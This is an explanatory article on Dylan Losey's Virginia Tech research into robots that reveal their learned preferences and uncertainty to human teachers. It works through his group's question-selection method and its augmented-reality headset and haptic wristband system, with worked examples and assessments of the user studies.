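# Dylan Losey's work on robots communicating what they have learned to humans

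## Why Losey argues that robots should report what they have learned

Dylan Losey is a roboticist at Virginia Tech whose research group builds robots that learn tasks from people. Most work on robot learning studies how a robot can work out what its teacher wants from demonstrations, corrections or answers to questions. Losey's group also studies how the robot can show its teacher what it has learned so far and where it remains uncertain.

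*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot arm that puts away dishes. The teacher wants the arm to stack the dishes and to carry them close to the table, so that a dropped plate does not break. After a few rounds of teaching, the arm has learned where to stack the dishes but has little information about how high to carry them. The teacher cannot see this, so they may keep correcting the stacking needlessly or stop teaching before the arm has learned the right carrying height.

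Losey joined Virginia Tech in 2020 and leads its Collaborative Robotics Lab, or Collab. According to Virginia Tech's *Dylan Losey named John R. Jones III Faculty Fellow*, he is now an associate professor of mechanical engineering, and a US National Science Foundation (NSF) CAREER award for early-career faculty supports part of his research. The lab states its goal as robots that "understand — and are understood by — their human partners". Losey was more specific about the second half of that goal in Virginia Tech's *CHCI Welcomes New Member* (2021), where he said he explores "how robots can reveal that learning back to the people around them".

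### What the robot learns, and from what

A trajectory is one complete motion of the robot, from start to finish: the arm lifts a plate, carries it across the table and sets it down. A feature is a property of the trajectory that the robot can measure. The dishes task has two, the height at which the arm carries the plate and the stacking distance, meaning how far from the stack the plate ends up. A reward function turns the features into a score that stands for what the teacher wants:

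R(trajectory) = θ · f(trajectory)

Here f lists the features and θ lists the preference weight for each one. The dot means that the robot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a teacher's weights are −0.8 for stacking distance and −0.6 for height. A trajectory that puts the plate exactly on the stack and travels at height 0.2 scores −0.12. Travelling at height 0.8 instead lowers the score to −0.48, while a trajectory at height 0.2 that ends 0.5 away from the stack scores −0.52. This teacher therefore slightly prefers a plate carried too high to one left off the stack.

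The robot can compute f, but it has to infer θ. It assigns a probability to each possible set of weights and revises those probabilities after every input from the teacher. Roboticists call this distribution the robot's belief. Habibian and colleagues summarize the belief with two numbers per feature, the average value the feature would take if the robot acted on what it has learned and the standard deviation around that average. In their example, the dish robot has an average stacking distance of 0 with a standard deviation of 0, and an average height of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A teacher who could see these four numbers would know what to work on next.

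Inputs reach the robot in several ways. In kinesthetic teaching the person takes hold of the arm and physically guides it through the task. In shared autonomy the person steers with a joystick while the robot adds assistance of its own, and the arm executes a blend of the two:

a = (1 − α) · a_h + α · a_r

The parameter α sets the balance between the person's command, a_h, and the robot's assistance, a_r. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Losey's lab, set α to 0.4, which gave the person's command the larger share. The robot has a list of possible goals, such as the shelves a cup might belong on, but doesn't know which one the person wants. After each joystick command, it raises the probability of the goals that would make such a command likely and lowers the probability of the others.

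A teacher can infer some of what a robot has learned without special equipment. During kinesthetic teaching, an arm that keeps pushing back when the person presses it toward the table suggests that the robot has not yet inferred the right height. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) use the term "implicit feedback" for whatever a person can infer about the robot's learning from its behavior alone. Explicit feedback is a separate signal that reports the learning, such as a picture on a screen or a vibration at the wrist.

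### Showing intent and showing inference

Roboticists had worked on making robots readable well before Collab took up the subject. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that the literature had often conflated. A motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion. If an arm is delivering a plate to the left-hand rack of two neighboring ones, a predictable motion goes straight there, while a legible motion swings wide to the left early on to rule out the other rack. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

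Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, extended the idea from goals to preferences. Their robot was a simulated self-driving car with its own trade-off between safety and efficiency. An aggressive car and a defensive car drive alike on an empty road, so a passenger can't tell them apart there, but they behave differently when merging next to another vehicle. The algorithm assumes the passenger starts with a range of possible weights θ for the trade-off and updates it after each example. It then picks the traffic situations that should lead the passenger to assign the most probability to the car's true weights. In the user study, one model of imperfect human inference led to significantly better examples than a model of exact inference, while the other imperfect models did about as well as the exact one. A robot therefore needs a decent model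 of how people draw conclusions to communicate its objectives well, and a plausible guess at such a model may be no better than assuming exact inference.

The car in that study had fixed preferences to convey, but a learning robot's belief changes with each input, so what it showed a minute ago may already be out of date. Mullen and colleagues distinguish between showing intent and showing inference, which matters for all of Losey's program. A robot shows intent when it reveals what it will do next, such as which shelf it currently plans to put the cup on. Showing inference means revealing which alternatives the robot is still considering, the probability it assigns to each, and where more teaching would help. Even if an arm moves very legibly toward the bottom shelf, the teacher cannot tell whether the robot gives that shelf a probability of 55 percent or 99 percent.

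The rule that Mullen and colleagues use to compute the robot's assistance makes the difficulty worse, because it can produce the same motion whether the robot is certain or uncertain of the goal. The robot chooses the action that minimizes its squared distance to the goals, weighted by each goal's probability. If it considers a top and a bottom shelf equally likely, it heads for the point midway between them, just as it would if it were certain that the goal was a middle shelf.

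A robot may still convey its inferences through motion. *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by researchers outside the lab, proposes legible motion as a way to convey the robot's belief while a person shares control. It includes a study in which 15 participants steered an arm toward one of two boxes only 8 centimeters apart, close enough that the two goals were easy to confuse. Inference involves more information than intent, but a robot may communicate either through movement, a display or touch.

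### From a hidden belief to the case for feedback

Losey's argument begins with the point that learning makes robots harder to predict. An older robot arm replayed a recorded demonstration with slight changes at most, so the person who gave the demonstration could foresee the result. A learning robot has to extrapolate. Someone who shows an arm how to insert one chair leg expects it to insert the remaining legs too, in positions that nobody demonstrated, but many different behaviors are consistent with that one example. Virginia Tech's *Senior design team publishes work in top robotics journal* (2021) compares this to film recommendations, where a viewer who rejects a scary film cannot tell whether the system will now avoid that film or all horror films.

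In their review, Habibian and colleagues describe a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. Watching the robot work closes part of this gap, but each run covers only one situation. The robot's behavior can also mislead the teacher. For example, when the robot asks how high to carry an object, it may show a trajectory that happens to miss the stack, and the teacher then concludes that the robot still has to learn stacking.

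Learning makes a robot harder to predict almost by definition, since a robot that only did what someone had shown it would not be generalizing. The rest of the argument is empirical. It requires that people form mistaken ideas about the robot, that a signal can correct those ideas without demanding too much attention, and that people act differently once they understand the robot better.

The most important of the expected changes is better teaching. Losey (2025), in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, gives the example of a user training a robot to make coffee: if the user knows that the robot is unsure where to place the cup, they can give more demonstrations of that step. He expresses the idea as a quantity that the robot's signals should maximize, the mutual information between the teacher's actions and what the robot has learned:

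I(u_H; θ | x) = H(u_H | x) − H(u_H | x, θ)

In this formula u_H is the teacher's action, x is the situation, and θ stands for the learned parameters of the robot's controller. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the dish robot is equally likely to need help with height or with stacking, and the teacher demonstrates one of the two. Without feedback, the teacher is equally likely to choose either one, whatever the robot has learned. Both entropies are then one bit, and their difference, the mutual information, is zero. If a signal leads the teacher to always demonstrate the missing part, the second entropy falls to zero and the mutual information rises to one bit. But it would also be one bit if the teacher misread the signal and always demonstrated the part the robot had already mastered. The formula therefore measures whether teachers respond to a signal, and only an experiment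 can show whether their response helps the robot.

Only some of the evidence in the 2023 review directly supports this step. Habibian and colleagues cite experiments by Sena and Howard that do support it directly, in which telling people when, where and how to give demonstrations led to more focused teaching and less mental burden. They also cite studies in which robots that chose their own questions learned faster than robots that asked at random. Those results show the value of letting the robot guide the exchange, but they would hold even if the person understood nothing about the robot's learning.

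*Teaching is a Process* (2026), from a separate line of work, suggests why understanding could matter anyway. It describes the strategies people use to teach robots. Some teachers act as coaches, who react to the robot in real time. Others act as designers, who adjust the task's difficulty to keep it just beyond the robot's current ability. A designer who misjudges that ability will make the task too easy or too hard.

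The second expected benefit concerns trust. Habibian and colleagues describe it both as an increase in a person's trust and as a closer match between that trust and what the robot can do. These can conflict, since an honest report that the robot is unsure should lower the teacher's trust for the time being. They cite studies in which people placed more trust in robots that explained themselves before acting or displayed their confidence, but they do not claim that communication always increases trust under any one definition. A rise in trust scores is weak evidence that trust matches the robot's abilities unless the same study also compares those scores with the robot's performance.

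Losey also expects the robot and the person to adapt to each other. In the chair example, the robot at first holds the base while the person adds the legs. Once the robot has learned to insert legs and the person has noticed, they can swap roles. The evidence for this is weaker. In one study that the review cites, the robot estimates how willing the person is to adapt and plans around that estimate, but it doesn't report what it has learned. In another, by Parekh and Losey, people played tag with a robot and gradually got a sense of where it would look for them, but only from how it played.

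### What to convey, through which interface, and how to check

Habibian and colleagues wrote their 2023 review because they objected to how researchers divide the work. Specialists in learning turn opaque models into explanations but seldom consider the device that will deliver them, while interface researchers build headsets, lights and wristbands but seldom design them for a robot whose knowledge is changing. The review proposes studying together what the robot should communicate, how it should do so, and how researchers can tell whether the person has understood.

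Deciding what to communicate is hard because a learned controller may contain thousands of parameters that mean nothing to a teacher. One solution is to build the model from readable parts. If a robot learns to open a door as three subtasks (reach, turn the handle, pull), the teacher can check each of them. The alternative is to train the model in the usual way and then extract a summary, such as the few critical states where a wrong action would have the worst consequences. The summary needs enough states that the teacher doesn't miss part of the policy, but no more than the teacher can take in.

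Implicit feedback needs no such summary, but it conflicts with efficiency. Designers try to reduce the number of demonstrations, corrections and answers that a robot needs from its teacher. Each one they remove takes away a chance for the teacher to see what the robot has learned.

The review describes a shift away from using computer screens to show what robots have learned, because screens flatten three-dimensional motion and draw the teacher's eyes away from the robot. In a comparison by Diehl and colleagues, people preferred augmented reality (graphics laid over the real scene) to a screen, but they spotted faulty robot motions no more accurately with it. Habibian and colleagues recommend using vision for continuous, detailed information, such as a planned trajectory, and sound or touch for occasional warnings that the robot is uncertain, since these reach a person who is looking elsewhere.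 The headset and wristband that Mullen and colleagues built divide the signals this way. Adding channels carelessly can confuse people and reduce their trust.

Measurement is the least settled part. To measure how well the robot has learned, researchers often use regret, which is the score of the best possible trajectory minus the score of the one the robot chooses, both under the teacher's true preferences. With the imaginary dish weights from earlier, a robot that stacks correctly but carries the plate at 0.8 when 0.2 was possible has a regret of 0.36. Researchers have no comparable number for how well the person understands what the robot has learned. A robot might reach zero regret while its teacher still expects it to drop the plate. Researchers mostly rely on questionnaires after the session, with statements such as "I could tell what the robot had learned". These measure how well people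 feel they understood, which may differ from how well they actually did. The review's trial of the framework, a chair-assembly study with 12 participants, combined such questions with measures of task performance.

Losey's CAREER project applies the same idea in control theory. In *Closing the Loop Between Learning and Communication for Assistive Robot Arms*, he describes learning and communication as two components of one closed-loop dynamical system, meaning one whose present state determines how it changes next. The intended users are elderly and disabled adults who need help with everyday tasks. The project aims to develop robust learning from the person and personalized feedback from the robot, and to join the two in a single mathematical model. As part of the project's educational work, deaf and blind high school students build interfaces for assistive arms.

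In Losey's 2025 account, what the robot has learned determines the signal it gives, the signal influences what the person does next, and the learning rule uses that action to update the robot. Because these steps form a loop, treating them separately can cause errors. Suppose a person sees on a display that the robot arm has inferred the right shelf, and lets go of the joystick. A learning rule designed for people who cannot see the robot's belief would learn nothing from the lack of a new command, even though the person has in effect confirmed the goal. Designers of a robot that reports what it has learned therefore have to revise their assumptions about what the person's actions mean.

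## Asking questions that show what the robot has learned

A robot that learns by asking questions can show its progress without any extra signal, because people draw conclusions from what it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* bases its method on this idea. In each question, the robot arm performs two trajectories, and the person picks the one they prefer or answers "I don't know". Habibian and colleagues choose each pair so that the answer gives the robot new information and the trajectories show the person what the robot has and has not learned. They posted a preprint in 2021 and published the work with fuller statistics in 2022.

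### Why an informative question can mislead

Earlier methods, including one from 2019 that Losey helped to develop, looked only for informative questions, whose answers tell the robot as much as possible about the person's preferences. The robot scores each candidate question Q by its expected information gain:

I(θ; q | Q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | q, Q)]

Here q is the person's answer, and θ and H are still the preference weights and entropy. For each question, the robot computes how uncertain about θ it would be after each possible answer, then averages over the answers it expects. It asks the question with the largest expected drop in uncertainty.

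The dish robot is unsure only about height, so asking a person to compare two trajectories with very different heights is informative. But a trajectory that stays high throughout cannot set the plate on the stack, so the two trajectories that differ most in height also differ in whether they stack the plate. This gives the person the false impression that the robot has not learned to stack.

A small calculation shows how the formula can favor such a pair. Suppose the robot has narrowed the weights for stacking distance and height to two equally likely candidates, (−0.8, −0.6) for a person who wants plates carried low and (−0.8, +0.6) for one who wants them carried high. In a clean question, both trajectories stack the plate, at heights 0.2 and 0.8. In a mixed question, one trajectory stacks the plate at height 0.2, while the other stays at height 1.0 and ends a distance of 1 from the stack.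 Under a standard model of noisy choice, in which the odds of picking a trajectory grow exponentially with its score, the clean question yields about 0.023 bits of information and the mixed one about 0.035. The informative robot therefore asks the mixed question, because its formula doesn't penalize the false impression.

### A model of how people read questions

To avoid misleading the person, the robot has to predict what they will conclude from a question. Habibian and colleagues start by summarizing the robot's belief as z*, the mean and standard deviation of each feature. The robot computes z* by finding the best trajectory for each set of weights it considers possible and measuring the features of these trajectories. For the dish robot, stacking distance has a mean and standard deviation of 0, while height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

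The person cannot see z*, but can form a belief about it from the questions. The model assumes that people remember only the last k questions and treat the robot's knowledge as fixed during that time:

b_H(z) ∝ P(z) · P(Q₁ | z) · … · P(Q_k | z)

In this formula, b_H(z) is the probability that the person assigns to the robot having learned z, P(z) is what they assumed beforehand, and Q₁ to Q_k are the remembered questions. The model still needs the likelihood that a robot with knowledge z would ask a particular question:

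P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

The robot computes μ_Q and σ_Q, the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the trajectories in the question. It then subtracts z from these, squares the differences and adds them up. This models a person who expects the robot to show what it would actually do. The person infers that the robot has learned a feature that stays the same in both trajectories and is unsure about one that varies.

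The most revealing question maximizes the person's belief in the true summary, b_H(z*). The table lists unnormalized scores for three questions the dish robot could ask.

| Two trajectories (stacking distance, height) | Means | Deviations | Squared distance from z* | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.3) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0.2) and (1, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.61 |
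| (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Repeating a type of question strengthens the impression it gives. Suppose a person thinks z* is as likely as an alternative in which the robot is unsure about both features, with means (0.5, 0.5) and deviations (0.5, 0.3). If the normalizing constants are equal, one question like the one in the top row raises the person's belief in z* from 50 to 62 percent, and three raise it to 82 percent. Three questions like the one in the middle row lower it from 50 to 18 percent.

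The bottom row corresponds to the paper's own example of a revealing question. Habibian and colleagues describe two trajectories with the same average height, one that starts low and ends high and another that starts high and ends low. A person would see the height fluctuate, but the robot would learn nothing from their answer about whether to carry plates high or low. If the height feature is an average over the trajectory, however, this pair has no spread in height and scores 0.91, below the plain pair at 0.2 and 0.8. The example fits the formula only if the features also record changes within a trajectory, for instance by measuring height at several points.

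In this example, the most revealing question is also useful to the robot. The two aims conflict more clearly once the robot is nearly certain. If its estimate of the height has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the robot reveals this best by showing trajectories at heights of 0.2 and 0.3, but the human's choice between two such similar trajectories gives it little information.

### Balancing the two aims

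The combined method adds the two scores together and asks the question with the highest total:

I(θ; q | Q) + λ · b_H(z*)

When the designer sets λ to zero, the robot asks purely informative questions, and as λ grows it moves toward purely revealing ones. For the dishes, Habibian and colleagues suggest a compromise in which both trajectories stack the plate where it belongs, but one stays low while the other starts high and comes down. The heights differ enough for the answer to be useful.

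Even with λ fixed, the robot's questions change over time. Proposition 1 in the paper states that the robot converges toward revealing questions. The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed and that the person always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. Under these conditions, each answer gives the robot less new information than the one before, because earlier answers have already provided some of the same information. As the information gain approaches zero, only the λ term still distinguishes one question from another.

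The proposition does not give a rate of convergence, and real people break its assumptions when they make mistakes or change their minds. Habibian and colleagues see this as a reason for the robot to keep asking questions that reveal what it has learned. If a few wrong answers have made the robot confident in a mistaken belief, the trajectories it shows will match that belief, which gives the person a chance to notice the error.

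### Tests with simulated people

The simulations compared the combined robot (λ = 1, k = 3) with robots that asked informative, revealing or random questions. Each robot put 20 questions to 100 simulated users with random preferences, in one task with a robot arm and another with a self-driving car. Habibian and colleagues measured human error (the gap between what the robot had learned and what the simulated user thought it had learned) and the robot's regret (lost reward).

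In the arm task, human error after 20 questions was 0.73 for the informative robot and 0.69 for the random one, so people learned no more about the robot from informative questions than from random ones. The error was lower for the revealing robot (0.37) and the combined robot (0.39). But the revealing robot did no better than the random one on regret, at 0.02 each, while the informative and combined robots were both below 0.01. The combined robot was close to the best on both measures.

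The combined robot's questions were not clearly easier to answer than the informative robot's. The paper describes them as slightly easier, but by the end of the arm task, simulated users answered "I don't know" 33 percent of the time with the combined robot and 30 percent with the informative one, a difference well within chance.

As expected, raising λ from 1 to 10 cut human error from 0.39 to 0.33 and raised regret from 0.001 to 0.008. Raising it to 100 increased regret to 0.020, about the level of random questions, without reducing human error further. When simulated users remembered only the latest question, their error did not fall during the session, but it fell to 0.36 when they remembered three questions and 0.26 when they remembered ten. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with λ = 1 and k of at least 3.

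The simulated people interpret questions with exactly the model that the robot uses to choose them, so a robot that optimizes for that model should achieve low human error. The simulations show that one question can serve both aims, but not that real people interpret questions this way.

### Tests with real people

Two online surveys tested the model. In the first, 50 participants watched videos of a robot arm that had to learn three preferences: its height, its distance from a ball and whether it should end above a bowl. After every three revealing questions, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot seemed to know each preference. When the robot was unsure only about height, they rated height about 2.7, the ball 4.67 and the bowl 4.15. When it was unsure about height and the ball, they rated those 2.22 and 2.17 and the bowl about 3.6. People could therefore tell known from unknown preferences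 from the questions alone. The survey did not compare revealing questions with informative or random ones, so it could not show that revealing questions work better.

The second survey, with another 50 people, tested whether it helps to reveal one preference at a time. Participants did about as well when a single question varied both height and distance from the ball (p = .66). There were only three preferences to track, so this is weak evidence about more complicated tasks. Habibian and colleagues expect that showing everything at once may stop working as the number of preferences grows.

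Ten people then taught a real robot arm in the lab to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. Each person taught every task twice, once with the informative robot and once with the combined one, without knowing which was which. The robot asked eight questions per task, drawn from a pool of 100 to 200, and then performed what it had learned. On 7-point scales, participants rated the combined robot's questions as significantly easier to answer than the informative robot's (5.40 against 4.12), more revealing (5.22 against 3.12) and better focused on particular parts of the task (4.97 against 3.72). Their ratings of how well the final behavior matched their wishes did not differ significantly (5.92 for the combined robot and 5.47 for the informative one, p = .233).

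The questions also changed as Proposition 1 predicts. Over the eight rounds, the combined robot's trajectories moved closer to the behavior it eventually learned, while the informative robot often kept showing trajectories far from it. The statistics deserve some caution. The tests have 78 degrees of freedom, more than ten people with one score per robot could supply, so the analysis seems to have treated several ratings from the same person as independent. A non-significant difference among ten people also doesn't establish that the two robots learned equally well.

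A follow-up with ten new participants tested whether people could tell what the robot had and had not learned. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, though it could learn which shelf to use and how far back to place the cup. After 12 questions from the informative robot, participants were unsure whether it had learned any of the three, and rated its knowledge of the shelf at 4.50 and of the placement at 4.15 on a 7-point scale. With the combined robot, they recognized that it had not learned which cup to pick up, and rated its knowledge of the shelf at 6.05 and of the placement at 6.60.

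In the stacking task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions, but participants answered all twelve with the informative robot and about six with the combined robot. This is the paper's closest result to a practical benefit, because people acted on what they understood and answered about half as many questions. However, the informative robot was a weak baseline because it had no other way to show its progress. A robot that asked informative questions and occasionally performed what it had learned would have been a stronger one.

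Some participants did not know which part of a question to focus on. If one trajectory gets the height right but misses the stack, and the other stacks at the wrong height, the person has to decide which failure matters more. Habibian and colleagues had expected people to choose based on the preference they cared about most, but several found such questions confusing. Their working hypothesis is that a robot can vary several features when showing what it knows, but should vary only one when gathering information.

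### What observers infer, and what a robot could say instead

The person in the model infers only means and deviations. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what real people infer when they watch a robot learn. They interviewed nine people, then showed 34 others videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot cleaned a room and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. The 816 written answers fell into four themes: the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns.

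The summary z* covers what the robot knows and part of what it is trying to do, but not how it decides or learns. Observers in Hilpert and colleagues' study filled in those parts with human-like explanations. In the interviews, for example, one inference was that the robot wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Someone who thinks this way might take a badly stacked plate for a slip or an experiment, while the model predicts that they will take it as a sign that the robot is uncertain. Observers also noticed the robots improving from one video to the next, while the model assumes that a person treats the robot's knowledge as fixed over the last k questions. The study showed people robots' behavior, not questions, so its results suggest where the model might fail but don't show that it does.

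A person's idea of what the robot knows can also go out of date when somebody else teaches it. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied this case with a simulated robot that was learning to set a table. The human teacher built pairs of examples, and before each of the teacher's rounds the robot showed a pair of its own to correct the teacher's mistaken beliefs about what it knew. Among 101 participants who took turns with a hidden simulated teacher, these corrections brought the robot's final belief closer to the true preferences than either no statement or a plain summary of the robot's average belief. The effects were small, and the corrections did not significantly outperform the summary on the improvement from the participants' own teaching alone.

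Other recent work has the robot state its uncertainty in words. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that a person's demonstrations leave underspecified. If the distance to a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may not have paid attention to it. The robot says it is uncertain about that distance and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm carrying a mug, this explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale. The reward got slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance (−0.018) or only performed what it had learned so far (−0.016).

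Much of the gain came from the robot weighting the new demonstrations as evidence about the feature it had told the person to focus on. Without this weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation also made the reward worse, and when every condition used the same weighting, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation still changed what people paid attention to. Those who had only watched the robot perform often misidentified the weak feature. A pair of trajectories can show both the means and the deviations in z*, but a single trajectory has no spread and can show only the means. Nobody has yet tested whether a revealing pair would have helped these participants as much as the spoken explanation did.

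Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, brought the explanations back to preference questions. Before each set of questions, the robot named the feature it was unsure about, which addresses the confusion participants reported to Habibian and colleagues. In a study with another 12 people, the explanations improved the learned reward, made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced workload. Participants did not significantly prefer the explanations, and some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

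The simulations gave some support to that complaint. When demonstrations had left one feature underspecified, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse, because answers about a single feature don't show the robot how to weigh it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest covering more features in the explanation as the robot becomes less uncertain. Their explanations also convey less than a revealing question is meant to, because the person learns which feature the robot is unsure about but not what it has learned about the others.

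## Showing inferred goals through augmented reality and touch

Asking questions works when the person has time to stop and watch two trajectories. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick cannot pause to do this, and may want to turn to other work once the robot has inferred the goal. For this situation, Mullen and colleagues built a system that combines an augmented reality headset with a wristband. The headset displays the goals that the robot estimates are likely, giving passive feedback that the person can see whenever they look at the robot. When the robot needs help, the wristband squeezes and vibrates, which is active feedback meant to interrupt the person and prompt them for input.

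The system began as an undergraduate project. According to Virginia Tech, five seniors finished it in spring 2021 with Losey as their adviser, and their paper appeared that autumn in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*.

### From a joystick command to a colored path

In the paper's running example, a person guides the arm as it puts a coffee cup on one of two shelves. The robot knows where both shelves are but not which one the person wants, so it starts by giving each a probability of 50 percent. After every joystick command it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

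b_new(g) ∝ P(a_h | s, g) · b(g)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, s is the arm's current position and a_h is the person's command. The robot estimates how likely the command would be if g were the goal:

P(a_h | s, g) ≈ exp(β · [Q_g(s, a_h) − Q_g(s, a_g)])

Q_g is the negative squared distance to the goal after an action, and a_g is the best action for reaching that goal. The constant β sets how much a single command counts. At β = 0 the robot treats commands as random, and at very high values it assumes the person never errs. Mullen and colleagues used β = 0.1.

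Suppose the gripper is at the shelves, two units below the top one and two units above the bottom one, and each command can move it one unit. The person pushes the joystick down. If the goal is the bottom shelf, this is the best possible command, so its likelihood is 1. If the goal is the top shelf, the command leaves the gripper three units away when the best command would have left it one unit away, so its likelihood is exp(−0.8), or about 0.45. The probability that the goal is the bottom shelf rises from 50 to 69 percent, and a second push down from the same position would raise it to 83 percent.

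The robot treats only the person's commands as evidence of their goal. If it also learned from its own assistance, it could drift toward a shelf and then count that movement as further evidence that the shelf was the goal.

The headset, a Microsoft HoloLens, draws a path from the gripper to each possible goal. Spheres mark positions along the way, and arrows show how the gripper would be turned at each one. A path is fully transparent when its goal has a probability near zero. As the probability grows, the path becomes visible and its color shifts from dull gray to bright orange. At the start of the task the person sees two equally strong paths, so they know they don't need to teach the robot to approach the shelves. They can also see that the robot is still considering both shelves, which they could not tell from its motion toward the midpoint. After a few downward pushes, the lower path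 stands out and the upper one fades.

### When to interrupt, and which way to point

A person who has looked away sees none of this. The robot could alert them whenever it is uncertain, but early in the task its uncertainty does little harm, because the arm has to travel toward the shelves either way. Mullen and colleagues therefore calculate what the robot expects to lose by acting on its current belief:

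C(s) = Σ b(g) · [Q_g(s, a_g) − Q_g(s, a_r)]

For each goal, the robot compares the best action, a_g, with the assistance it is about to give, a_r. It weights each difference by that goal's probability and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold the designer chose, the arm is in a critical state and the wristband prompts the person.

Suppose the shelves are again two units above and below the gripper, but ten units ahead of it. If both shelves are equally likely to be the goal, the robot moves one unit straight forward, and C is about 0.4. When the shelves are only two units ahead, the same step gives a C of about 1.7, because the routes to the two shelves now diverge sharply. With a threshold of 1, the wristband would stay still at ten units and prompt the person at two. If the robot gave the bottom shelf a probability of 95 percent, C at two units would be only about 0.3, so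 the wristband would stay still and the person could carry on with other work.

This rule can't detect a confident mistake because the robot calculates the loss from its own belief. If the cup belongs on the top shelf but the robot assigns a 95 percent probability to the bottom one, C is still 0.3 and the person gets no prompt. They would see the error only if they were looking through the headset, which would show a bright path to the wrong shelf.

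Once the robot has decided to prompt the person, it picks the prompt with the largest expected information gain about the goal, the same measure it uses to select informative questions. It delivers the prompt through a wristband that looks like a watch. A small motor reels in a cord to squeeze the wrist, and six vibration motors are evenly spaced around the flexible band. Vibrations that alternate between the top and bottom motors signal the person to move the arm up or down, and vibrations that alternate between the left and right motors signal a sideways movement. A third pattern runs around the whole band.

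If a person is equally likely to want either of two shelves, the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty. If people always answer an up-or-down prompt correctly, their response removes that whole bit. If they are right 90 percent of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the robot gains about 0.53 bits of information. A left-or-right prompt gives the robot no information, because a person who wants the top shelf is as likely to move left as one who wants the bottom shelf.

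The robot uses the same model of joystick commands to predict how reliable the answers will be. With the gripper at the shelves as in the first example and β = 0.1, it expects the right answer only 69 percent of the time. This reduces the value of an up-or-down prompt to about 0.11 bits, though that prompt is still the best choice. With more goals, one prompt may not be enough even if the answer is reliable, because eight equally likely goals amount to three bits of uncertainty and a choice between two directions can remove at most one bit.

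### The study with ten teachers

Ten people from the Virginia Tech community used a joystick to teach a robot arm while following a moving target with a mouse in a computer game. The game's screen was at a right angle to the robot, so they could not watch both at once. Each participant tried four kinds of feedback, in varying order.

| Condition | Passive feedback | Active feedback |
|---|---|---|
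| Screen | Probability of each goal, beside the game | Text alert |
| Headset | Colored paths | None |
| Wristband | None | Squeeze and vibration |
| Headset and wristband | Colored paths | Squeeze and vibration |

Participants taught the arm four tasks. The first was to place a cup on the front or back of one of two shelves, either upright or on its side, which made eight possible goals. In the second, the arm carried a strawberry to a plate and had to learn whether to go through, over, or to the left or right of an obstacle. The third was to put a bottle of glue on the correct part of a shelf. The fourth began like the third, but halfway through, the robot lost what it had inferred and participants had to teach it again.

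Mullen and colleagues measured how long participants steered the robot and how well they did in the game. They also calculated teaching efficiency by dividing the robot's final probability for the correct goal by the steering time. Of the four conditions, using the headset and wristband together led to the lowest steering time and the highest teaching efficiency (p < .01). Participants also preferred this combination in the questionnaires.

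Contrary to Mullen and colleagues' prediction, the headset alone did not minimize steering time. They had expected people to let go of the joystick once they saw that the robot had understood. Over all tasks, steering time with the headset did not differ significantly from steering time with the screen (p = .55) or the wristband (p = .93), and the headset reduced it only in the obstacle task. One likely reason is that people busy with the game missed what the headset showed.

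The game scores fit that explanation. Participants scored higher in the two conditions with the wristband than in the two without it (p < .01), so they seem to have relied on the prompts and spent less time checking the robot. Adding the headset made no significant difference to the game score (p = .65), so the wristband alone was enough to free people's attention. The headset helped with the teaching, which went better with both devices than with the wristband alone.

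Teaching efficiency is the robot's final certainty about the right goal divided by steering time, so a shorter session can raise the score even if the robot ends up less certain. A robot that reaches 90 percent certainty after six seconds of steering scores 0.15 per second, while one that reaches 60 percent after three seconds scores 0.20. The result shows that people got more from each second of steering, which is useful to a busy teacher, but it does not show that the robot had learned more by the end.

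It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the headset itself. The screen offered both passive and active feedback but still did worse than the headset and wristband together, so having both kinds is not enough. Its text alert appeared on the same screen where people were playing, yet they scored lower than with a vibration at the wrist. The study did not test the screen with the wristband. Mullen and colleagues acknowledge that this pairing might have matched their system, since the screen performed about as well as the headset. The pairing would also have avoided the HoloLens, which several participants found uncomfortable.

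The study also had no condition without feedback, so the results don't show how any of the conditions compares with no feedback at all. No condition used a plain vibration without a direction, so the rule for choosing the direction wasn't tested on its own.

The most basic restriction is that the robot must know all possible goals in advance. If the person wants a middle shelf that is not among them, the robot will divide its probability between the other two shelves, however clearly the person steers. The headset may help the person notice the omission, since it shows no path to the middle shelf, but the system gives them no way to add that shelf as a goal.

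### Later systems with headsets and wristbands

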